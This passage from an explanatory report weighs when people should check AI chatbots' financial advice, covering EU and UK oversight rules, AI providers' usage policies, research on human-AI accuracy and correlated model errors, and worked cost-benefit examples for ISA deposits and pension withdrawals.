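Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The systems the Act classes as high-risk include those that assess people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

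A separate article requires the organisation using the system, such as a lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But neither article requires a person to review every credit decision. A lender might comply by having a trained employee monitor patterns in refusals and investigate unusual cases. The reference to automation bias is welcome, but reviewers who know about this bias can still trust the system's output too much.

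The Act's oversight rules were due to apply to credit scoring from 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027, so lenders don't yet have to comply. Data protection law already gives people in the EU and the UK some right to ask for human intervention when a firm uses only automated means to make a significant decision about them, such as refusing a loan.

These laws protect a borrower whose lender uses AI, but they do much less for a borrower who asks a chatbot which loan to take, because the Act doesn't list that use as high-risk.

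### Conditions set by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, set their own conditions in their usage policies. OpenAI's policy effective 29 October 2025 bans "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include insurance, and financial activities and credit. The policy also bans providing tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.

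Anthropic's policy of 15 September 2025 is stricter about who reviews. When a business uses Claude to give consumers advice in a high-risk field, including finance, "a qualified professional in that field must review the content or decision" before it is final. The business must also disclose that it is using AI.

OpenAI's policy applies to everyone who uses its services, but it does little for someone deciding about their own savings. Reading ChatGPT's answer before moving the money arguably counts as human review, even though the reader is the non-expert who needed help. Anthropic's condition applies to businesses that build consumer products on Claude. A budgeting app that uses Claude to recommend funds would need a professional to review each recommendation, but the app's customers could ask Claude the same question directly and get an answer nobody had reviewed.

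Both policies are also contracts. OpenAI or Anthropic can cut off a business that breaks the rules, but a customer who received unreviewed advice usually isn't a party to the contract and can't enforce it.

### The saver without a reviewer

Suppose someone with £30,000 in cash wants to know whether to invest it. The rules that apply depend on who they ask.

| Source of the recommendation | Who is responsible for it | Required review |
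|---|---|---|
| Regulated adviser using AI | The advice firm and its senior managers | The firm must make sure the advice is suitable |
| Bank's own AI tool | The bank and its senior managers | The bank decides where a person reviews or approves |
| Consumer app built on Claude | The app's developer, and possibly a regulated firm | A qualified professional, under Anthropic's policy |
| ChatGPT or Claude used directly | Mostly the user | None by anyone else |

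The last row involves many people. The FCA equates a fifth of UK adults with 11 million people. On that basis, the 16% who use AI for personal finance would number nearly 9 million, although some of them use a bank's tool.

The FCA says that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice, but the law may not require that conclusion. The solicitor Gareth Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that it deserves serious scrutiny. In July, the FCA was considering whether to bring ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under its oversight, according to Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers*. In October, it still described them as outside its remit, though a tool built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. This distinction may make sense legally,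 but it does less to protect savers, because a chatbot can give the same bad answer as a specialised tool.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

A human-review requirement would help only if the reviewers caught errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they generally relied on people being able to oversee algorithms effectively, while the evidence suggested that people mostly could not.

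Green also argues that these policies do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of a bad algorithm by saying that an official makes the final decision, even if the official nearly always accepts the algorithm's recommendation. The agency keeps the algorithm, and the official takes the blame for its mistakes. Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say before an agency could adopt the algorithm.

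Green wrote about governments, whose decisions people can't easily avoid, whereas a saver can ignore a chatbot. But the argument applies to consumer finance in one important way, because a label such as "reviewed by a professional" could make people less careful. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and users act on 60% of the wrong ones, making six bad decisions per 100 answers. If a reviewer catches 30% of the errors, seven wrong answers remain, and if the label leads users to act on 90% of those, they make 6.3 bad decisions. With these figures, review reduces bad decisions only if the reviewer catches more than a third of the errors. The calculation leaves out that users would probably follow more of the good answers too.

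Supporters of these rules usually reply that a named reviewer provides accountability even if the reviewer misses errors. The reviewer has to explain the decision, keep a record of it and face consequences for carelessness, which could also make them try harder.

The reply is convincing when the named person has real control. A senior manager can withdraw a faulty system or hire more reviewers, but the employee with 200 complaints a day can do neither, and making that employee responsible would mainly protect the employer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure.

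### A review requirement that already exists

UK pension law already has a requirement of this kind, and its record supports both Green's argument and the reply to it. A defined benefit pension pays a guaranteed income for life. Since 2015, anyone with one worth more than £30,000 has had to take advice from an authorised adviser before exchanging it for a pot of money they can draw on freely. The scheme must confirm that they have done so before it makes the transfer.

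Thousands of members of the British Steel Pension Scheme transferred out in 2017 and 2018 after taking this compulsory advice. The FCA later found that nearly half of the advice it reviewed was unsuitable. Many advisers were paid only if the transfer went ahead, which gave them a reason to approve it. However, because regulated firms had given the advice, members could claim compensation, which they could not have done if they had relied on ChatGPT. In 2023 the FCA began a scheme that made firms review their past advice and pay for the losses it had caused.

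The pension rule also shows that a review requirement could work when it applies to the transaction. The rule applies to a transfer whether the idea came from a chatbot, a relative or a newspaper, and the pension scheme can enforce it by refusing to release the money. A rule for chatbots' answers would be much harder to enforce, because users could switch to a foreign service or run a model on their own computer.

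### Whether to require checks more widely

The best argument for requiring human review more widely is that it would reach people who feel sure of a wrong answer. Voluntary checking depends on doubt, and access to AI reduced doubt in the film trivia experiments.

A requirement would also apply to everyone else, including people who asked a simple question and got a correct answer. If the 9 million each asked one question a month and a professional spent ten minutes reviewing each answer, the reviews would take about 18 million hours a year, or the work of roughly 11,000 full-time reviewers. Many of the questions would be simple ones, such as what the ISA allowance is. The requirement would also lead some people to give up and do nothing.

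UK Finance (2025), the trade body for banks, argues that regulators shouldn't introduce rules for AI agents until they understand the technology well, and that supervision should be proportionate and aimed at specific uncertainties. Banks have an interest in fewer rules, but the mixed results from trials of warnings and forced steps support part of this argument.

These arguments favour a narrow requirement. A compulsory check is easiest to defend when the action is irreversible, the possible loss is large and a firm that already handles the money can enforce the check. The check also needs a reviewer whose pay doesn't depend on what they recommend. Few of the everyday decisions people ask a chatbot about meet these conditions, though a large pension withdrawal often does.

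### Certifying the system

An alternative is to test the AI once and let people use it without a separate review of each answer. This spreads the cost over all its users and protects people who would never think to check.

A certificate usually means that an outside body has examined the system or the process behind it. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a system has a certain property for every possible input. For a robo-adviser, an automated service that chooses and manages investments, a developer might want to prove that:

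for every client x, if x is risk-averse, then the portfolio f(x) is low-risk

A computer program checks whether the rule can ever fail. If it can, the program produces an example of a client who would get the wrong portfolio, and the developer has to fix the system.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues tested whether these assurances affect what people do (*Formal verification for roboadvisors*, 2025). They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and being able to give any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. The rest would go into an account that lost value to inflation. One group had a robo-adviser called FinBot and no information about its quality. A second group read that TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, had certified FinBot, and a third read that it had been verified by mathematical proof. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

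| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no quality information | €51,673 | €50,000 | 3.16 |
| FinBot, certified | €54,454 | €50,000 | 3.06 |
| FinBot, formally verified | €56,020 | €65,000 | 3.04 |
| Human, certified | €59,696 | €62,500 | 3.27 |

Neither certification nor verification had a significant effect on trust or the amount invested. Tausch and colleagues point out that the median investment was higher for the verified version, but a rank-based test of the investments showed no significant difference either. People with the verified FinBot did report a better understanding of it than people who had no quality information. On average, participants invested about €5,600 more with the human than with the three versions of FinBot, a significant difference.

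Participants paid far more attention to results. The researchers told half of them that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Those with gains rated their adviser's dependability at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for those with losses, even though the researchers had named market conditions as one cause. A real saver might similarly abandon a sound adviser after a bad year or trust a reckless one after a good year.

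Participants used imaginary money and received only a short explanation of formal verification, so people might respond differently with their own savings. The experiment also didn't test whether certified systems give better advice. A system that makes fewer mistakes protects its users whether or not they notice the certificate. If certificates don't increase trust, they are unlikely to make users careless, which is an advantage over the "reviewed by a professional" label.

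The difficulty of defining good advice limits certification more. FinBot's proof would show that its advice fits the client's stated attitude to risk, but Ross and Lo's objection to relying so heavily on that one trait would still apply. A general-purpose chatbot is harder still to certify, because users can ask it anything in their own words and its developer may update it every few months. Mills gives this sort of reason for saying that checks on higher-risk uses can't be one-off.

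Certification is more realistic for narrow tasks with a settled right answer. A testing body could ask a chatbot 1,000 questions about current tax allowances and deadlines after each update and publish the results. That would catch many of the out-of-date figures Which? found and give users a better estimate of p. The certificate would cover only tax facts, so users would still have to decide whether to open the account.

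## The cost of checking compared with the cost of errors

Someone who asks a chatbot directly has no reviewer unless they arrange one, so they have to judge whether a check is worth its price. Under the break-even rule, a check is worth it when p × d × L is greater than C + (1 − p) × f × M. Here p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check catches a wrong answer, and L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer. C is the cost of the check, f is the chance that it overturns a correct answer, and M is the average loss when it does. Good figures exist for C, but p, d and L mostly have to be assumed.

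### What time and advice cost

The examples so far have valued an hour of the user's time at £20. The FCA uses a lower figure when it estimates what a new rule would cost consumers. It starts from £6.60 an hour in 2022 prices, the Department for Transport's value for time saved on leisure journeys. People mind losing time more than they welcome gaining it, and long losses bother them more per minute than short ones. The FCA adjusts for both and arrives at £9.81 an hour for a half-hour task.

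In *Valuing Consumers' Time in our Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Batley and Dekker (2023) assessed this method for the FCA and gave an upper bound of 4.65 times the base value, or about £31 an hour. The FCA may use this higher value when it separately counts the money people gain from searching and switching. The break-even rule also counts that money separately, which is a reason to use a value above £9.81. The Resolution Foundation's *Low pay has stopped falling for the first time in 15 years* projects that two-thirds of median hourly pay will be close to £13.40 in 2027, so a value of £20 is roughly the median wage.

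The way a financial adviser charges matters as much as the rate. Advisers charge an average of £205 an hour, and paying by the hour suits a single question. Many instead take a percentage of the money involved, and Which? puts the usual initial charge at 1% to 4%. Hargreaves Lansdown's *Financial advice charges* gives examples of £2,000 for one-off advice on £100,000 and £8,500 on £500,000, before any VAT. Someone with a £500,000 pension who wants advice on withdrawing £100,000 could therefore pay either amount, depending on whether the adviser charges for the withdrawal or the whole pension. Guidance from MoneyHelper, Citizens Advice and Pension Wise is free.

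### An £80 purchase that can be returned

Suppose an AI tool recommends a pair of £80 headphones that the buyer can return for a full refund, and there is a 10% chance that they are the wrong choice. Returning them costs £4 in postage and ten minutes of the buyer's time, worth £3.33, so the loss from a wrong choice, L, is £7.33. Reading the manufacturer's specifications for five minutes costs £1.67 and, by assumption, catches half of the mistakes. This check prevents an expected loss of only 37p, which is less than it costs, so the buyer should order the headphones and try them.

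This assumes the buyer will return a bad pair. A buyer who forgets to return it loses £80, so checking first is worthwhile if the chance of missing the return deadline is more than about one in three.

### A £25,000 ISA deposit

A saver who doesn't know that the annual ISA limit is £20,000 plans to pay in £25,000 this tax year, and a chatbot has accepted the figure. Looking up the limit on a government page takes five minutes, which costs £1.67 if the saver's time is worth £20 an hour. Assume that chatbots get a fact like this wrong 10% of the time, although ChatGPT and Copilot both missed this mistake when Which? tested them. Assume also that the lookup catches 90% of these errors, since a hurried saver might misread the page or find an old one.

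A basic-rate taxpayer would owe at most £40 a year on the interest from the extra £5,000, and sorting out the account might take an hour, worth £20, so the loss L is £60. The £40 counts as a loss only if the saver had another tax-free place for the money, such as Premium Bonds, because otherwise they would have owed the tax anyway. The lookup prevents an expected loss of £5.40, about three times its cost.

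A full review would not be worth the £225 it costs, which is £205 for an hour with an adviser plus £20 for the saver's own time. Even a perfect adviser could prevent only £6 of expected loss from this error. The adviser might also notice other problems. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the saver will need the money soon and lose £3,000 by selling investments at a bad time, and that the adviser would catch this 80% of the time. That would raise the expected benefit by £120 to £126, which is well below £225. The saver can also consider whether they will need the money soon without paying an adviser.

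Delay adds to the cost of a full review. If finding an adviser takes three weeks, and the £25,000 would earn 3 percentage points more in its new account, the wait costs about £43. It could cost far more near the end of the tax year. At 4% interest, a basic-rate taxpayer who misses the 5 April deadline and has no other allowance to use would owe £160 a year in tax on the interest from £20,000 held outside an ISA. The five-minute lookup can still be done on the evening of the deadline.

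### A £100,000 pension withdrawal

Suppose someone wants to take £100,000 from a £500,000 pension to pay off their mortgage, and a chatbot has told them how to do it. L is £17,500, the possible tax bill from one model's mistake in Saturn's test. We assume a 20% chance of a serious mistake, because several tax rules interact, and an adviser who catches 70% of such mistakes. Five hours of advice at £205 an hour costs £1,025, and valuing the client's own five hours at £100 brings the total to £1,125. The adviser prevents an expected loss of £2,450, so the review is worth paying for.

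If the adviser instead charges £8,500 for advice on the whole pension, a wrong answer would have to cost about £61,000 for the review to be worth the fee. In that case it makes sense to look for an adviser who charges by the hour. Thomas describes two ways to reduce the cost. The Pensions Advice Allowance lets people with a defined contribution pension withdraw up to £500 tax-free to pay for advice, at most once per tax year and three times in total. An employer can also pay for up to £500 of advice without the employee owing income tax on it.

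The free Pension Wise appointment should come first. If it takes an hour and catches 40% of serious mistakes, it prevents £1,400 of expected loss for £20 of the person's time. If the appointment reveals no mistake, the chance that there is one falls from 20% to about 13%. Checking with the adviser then prevents about £1,600 of expected loss, which is still more than the £1,125 cost, provided the adviser is as good at catching mistakes Pension Wise missed as at catching mistakes in general.

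Here too, one decisive fact is quick to check. Take a retiree in England whose other income exactly uses up their tax-free personal allowance. A quarter of the £100,000 is normally tax-free, which leaves £75,000 to tax. If the retiree takes it all in one tax year, they owe £22,460 in income tax, because almost half of it falls into the 40% band. If they split it equally between two tax years, they owe £15,000 in total. They could find this £7,460 difference in a few minutes with an official tax calculator, if they think to try both options.

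An adviser is more useful for the questions a client wouldn't think to ask. Live Science's *AI is giving people bad money advice* gives the example of Suzy, a fictional 63-year-old American who gets advice from a chatbot on when to claim her state pension and how much of her retirement savings to convert to another type of account. The advice may have ignored two facts that no calculator would show: her spouse is younger and in poor health, and the conversion would raise her Medicare premiums two years later.

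If the mortgage rate is 5%, waiting six weeks for the adviser also adds up to £577 of interest, less whatever the money earns in the pension during that time. The review is still worthwhile at a total cost of about £1,700. But if the plan is to split the withdrawal between two tax years, waiting past 5 April could eliminate the whole £7,460 saving unless the retiree can delay the second half for another year.

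### Two hundred small purchases a month

Suppose an AI agent makes 200 purchases a month, averaging £10 each. Four of them (2%) are mistakes, and the user gets half the money back through refunds, so each mistake costs £5. Approving every purchase takes 30 seconds, or 100 minutes a month, which costs £33.33 if the user's time is worth £20 an hour. If the user catches half of the mistakes, approving every purchase saves £10 a month, which is less than it costs.

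A lower value of time could change this. The FCA's method values a one-minute loss at about £4.40 an hour, so the prompts would cost roughly £7 a month. If the 100 minutes were counted as a single loss, they would cost about £18. It is hard to say which figure is right for 200 small interruptions. The calculation also assumes that the user reads the 200th prompt as carefully as the first, which is unlikely. Looking through the month's orders for ten minutes costs £3.33 and is probably how the user would get the refunds anyway.

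### Which input changes the answer

The table changes one assumption at a time. Each amount in the last four columns is the expected loss that the check prevents, which the reader can compare with the cost of the check.

| Decision | Cost of check | Original inputs | Different p | Different d | Different L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £80 purchase | £1.67 | £0.37 | £0.73 (p = 20%) | £0.66 (d = 90%) | £4.00 (L = £80) |
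| ISA deposit, government page | £1.67 | £5.40 | £0.54 (p = 1%) | £3.00 (d = 50%) | £1.80 (L = £20) |
| Pension withdrawal, hourly adviser | £1,125 | £2,450 | £1,225 (p = 10%) | £1,050 (d = 30%) | £1,044 (L = £7,460) |
| 200 agent purchases | £33.33 | £10 | £50 (p = 10%) | £18 (d = 90%) | £20 (L = £10) |

For the headphones, only the possible loss (L) could change whether checking is worthwhile, so the buyer should find out whether they can return them. For the ISA, only the chatbot's error rate (p) could, and the lookup is worthwhile unless that rate is below about 3%. Whether an agent's prompts are worth reading also depends on its error rate, so a user could review each purchase by a new agent before approving it for the first few weeks, then stop if the agent makes few mistakes.

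The pension withdrawal is the hardest case because d and L can each change whether the review is worth paying for, and nobody has measured d for advisers reviewing a chatbot's advice. With the original p and L, the adviser has to catch at least 32% of serious mistakes for the review to be worth the fee.

### When adding a person lowers accuracy

So far f has been zero, which is reasonable when the check is a government page but optimistic when it is a person. In experiments, people who review an AI's answers often change correct ones to wrong ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations,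 a small effect.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI. When the person was better alone, the combination beat both by 0.46. Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate this:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
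| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These scores set limits on d and f. The AI got 27% of the birds wrong, and people raised its accuracy by 17 percentage points, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. On the hotel reviews, people lowered its accuracy by 4 points, so they must have overturned at least 5.5% of its correct answers, and more if they also corrected some mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. A non-expert checking an AI's answer about pensions is probably more like the people who judged the hotel reviews than those who classified the birds.

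A check raises accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than the number of correct answers it overturns. If 10% of answers are wrong and the checker catches half of them, accuracy falls when the checker overturns more than 5.6% of the correct answers. If 1% are wrong and the checker still catches half, the limit is about 0.5%. Second-guessing chatbots on instinct therefore does more harm to accuracy as they improve. But a cautious checker can lower accuracy and still save money if, for example, overturning a correct answer costs £20 and following a wrong one costs £2,000.

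The 2024 results are now mostly out of date, since few of the experiments involved generative AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall shortfall disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. But the shortfall returned in a much larger update by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in which AI agents collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, all on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. The team audited only small samples of the agents' work, and the experiments varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one decision.

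Some experiments find that people working with an AI do better than the AI alone. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), GPT-4o scored 71% alone, and people working with it scored higher. They improved even on questions the AI couldn't answer alone, so they weren't simply copying it.

The way people and AI work together may explain part of the difference. The 2026 update found better results when they handled separate parts of a task. For a financial decision, the user could supply the facts about their own life and leave the arithmetic to the AI, instead of trying to judge the whole answer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative signs that people did better when they learned how their decisions had turned out, though savers rarely get this feedback in time to use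 it. AI explanations were associated with better results when people also got this feedback, and with worse results when they didn't.

The best way for an ordinary user to avoid rejecting correct answers is to overturn an answer only when a source contradicts it. If a chatbot's answer about a pension rule feels wrong, looking up the rule is better than doing the opposite of what the chatbot suggested.

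### Asking a second model

Asking another chatbot takes about a minute and needs no expertise. How much it helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that both are wrong:

both wrong = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 when a mistake by one model doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. Suppose the user's chatbot is wrong 10% of the time and the second model 5%. If the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of questions, so the second model would miss only one in 20 of the chatbot's mistakes. If the errors overlap as much as possible, both are wrong on 5% of questions, and the second model would miss half of the chatbot's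 mistakes.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims. In one set of tests, which used the models' internal signals, the correlation averaged 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different ones. In the example above, these values give detection rates of about 71% and 78%. Choosing a model from another company should therefore help a little, but in practice it made almost no consistent difference to how often both models accepted a false claim, because the models' own error rates mattered more.

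When the models disagree, the user still has to look up the answer, which would happen on about 11% of questions in the example with models from different families. For the ISA deposit, asking a second model takes a minute, and checking the government page takes another five if the models disagree. This approach costs 51p on average and prevents £4.21 of expected loss. The net gain is £3.70, almost the same as the £3.73 from going straight to the page. When more money is at stake, going straight to the page is the better choice.

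Other evidence suggests that 78% is optimistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models overlapped more. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This test may be the closest of these to a question about tax rules, since both concern one country's law. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%, even though at least one model was right on 98% of the questions.

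Different models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with about 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. A borrower who asks all three whether mortgage rates will fall therefore learns little more than by asking one.

Consulting more models helps only up to a point, because all of them get some questions wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave a set of maths problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about twice the share predicted by a standard statistical model of their correlations. That figure rests on only 17 problems, and newer models would presumably solve some of them. Chen concludes that combining models rarely beats using the best one, at least for tasks with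 checkable answers. A user with one good paid model may therefore gain little by consulting several weaker free ones.

### Asking the same model again

Repeating the question is even quicker, but it mainly catches random errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. On 77% of a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. By these figures, about seven in ten of its wrong answers were ones it gave at least 80% of the time. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller test of three newer Claude models found similar overconfidence. Getting the same answer again is therefore only weak evidence that it is right, though a changed answer is a useful warning.

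A saver can also ask opposite questions in separate chats, such as whether they can pay £25,000 into ISAs this year and whether £20,000 is the most they can pay in. If the chatbot answers yes to both, it has contradicted itself and at least one answer must be wrong. Gorbett and colleagues use pairs like this to find errors without knowing the right answers, but a model that is consistently wrong passes the test. With the bias towards "yes" removed, contradictions exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared.

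An official calculator is a good independent check on a chatbot's answer, because its maker builds in the current rules and its mistakes are unlikely to match the chatbot's. It is the best substitute for an expert for checking a tax bill, a pension forecast or the cost of a loan. It doesn't show whether the user should take the loan, and its answer will be wrong if the user enters the wrong income or copies a mistaken figure from the chatbot.

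### Losses a household can't absorb

Expected value works well for the agent's 200 purchases because good and bad luck average out within a month or two. But a large pension withdrawal may happen only once in a lifetime, and a person who gets the wrong answer loses £17,500, not the average of £3,500.

The same loss also hurts a poorer household more. Economists often allow for this by assuming that doubling someone's money always improves their life by the same amount, whether they start with £1,000 or £50,000. On that assumption, a household with savings of W that has a chance q of losing L should pay up to this much to remove the risk:

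W × [1 − (1 − L ÷ W)^q]

Suppose there is a 1% chance that an AI's answer leads to a £1,900 loss. The expected loss is £19, so under the ordinary rule a check that takes two hours, valued at £40 in total, is not worthwhile even if it catches every mistake. That is correct for a household with £100,000, which should pay no more than about £19 for the check. But a household with £2,000 should pay up to £59, because the loss would leave it with only £100, so the check is worthwhile for that household.

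Debt can cause distress as well as financial loss. The FCA has a method for valuing that distress in money, meant for use only when there is strong evidence that a rule would affect people's wellbeing. In its example, cutting a person's household bill arrears from £500 to £200 improves their wellbeing by an amount worth £641 in 2019 prices. By the same method, a mistake that raises arrears from £200 to £500 costs the person £300 and causes distress valued at £641. The £20 check in the first break-even example is justified only if the loss would be more than £400, so the £300 alone wouldn't justify it, but the combined £941 would.

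In JD Power's US survey, the largest group using AI for financial advice was people it classed as "overextended", who may be slightly over budget and have some debt, according to Michigan Public. They asked about things like making their money go further and got suggestions such as buying store-brand cereal, which nobody needs to check. They should be much more careful with an answer about skipping a loan payment or cancelling insurance.

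The households with most reason to check an answer are also the least able to pay for a check. The household with £2,000 should spend up to £59 to remove its risk, but an hour with an adviser costs £205. Free guidance is the realistic choice, which for debts means an established charity. Thomas warns that some firms imitate debt charities in their adverts and may steer people towards expensive or unsuitable solutions, so it is worth finding the charity's details through MoneyHelper instead of clicking an advert.
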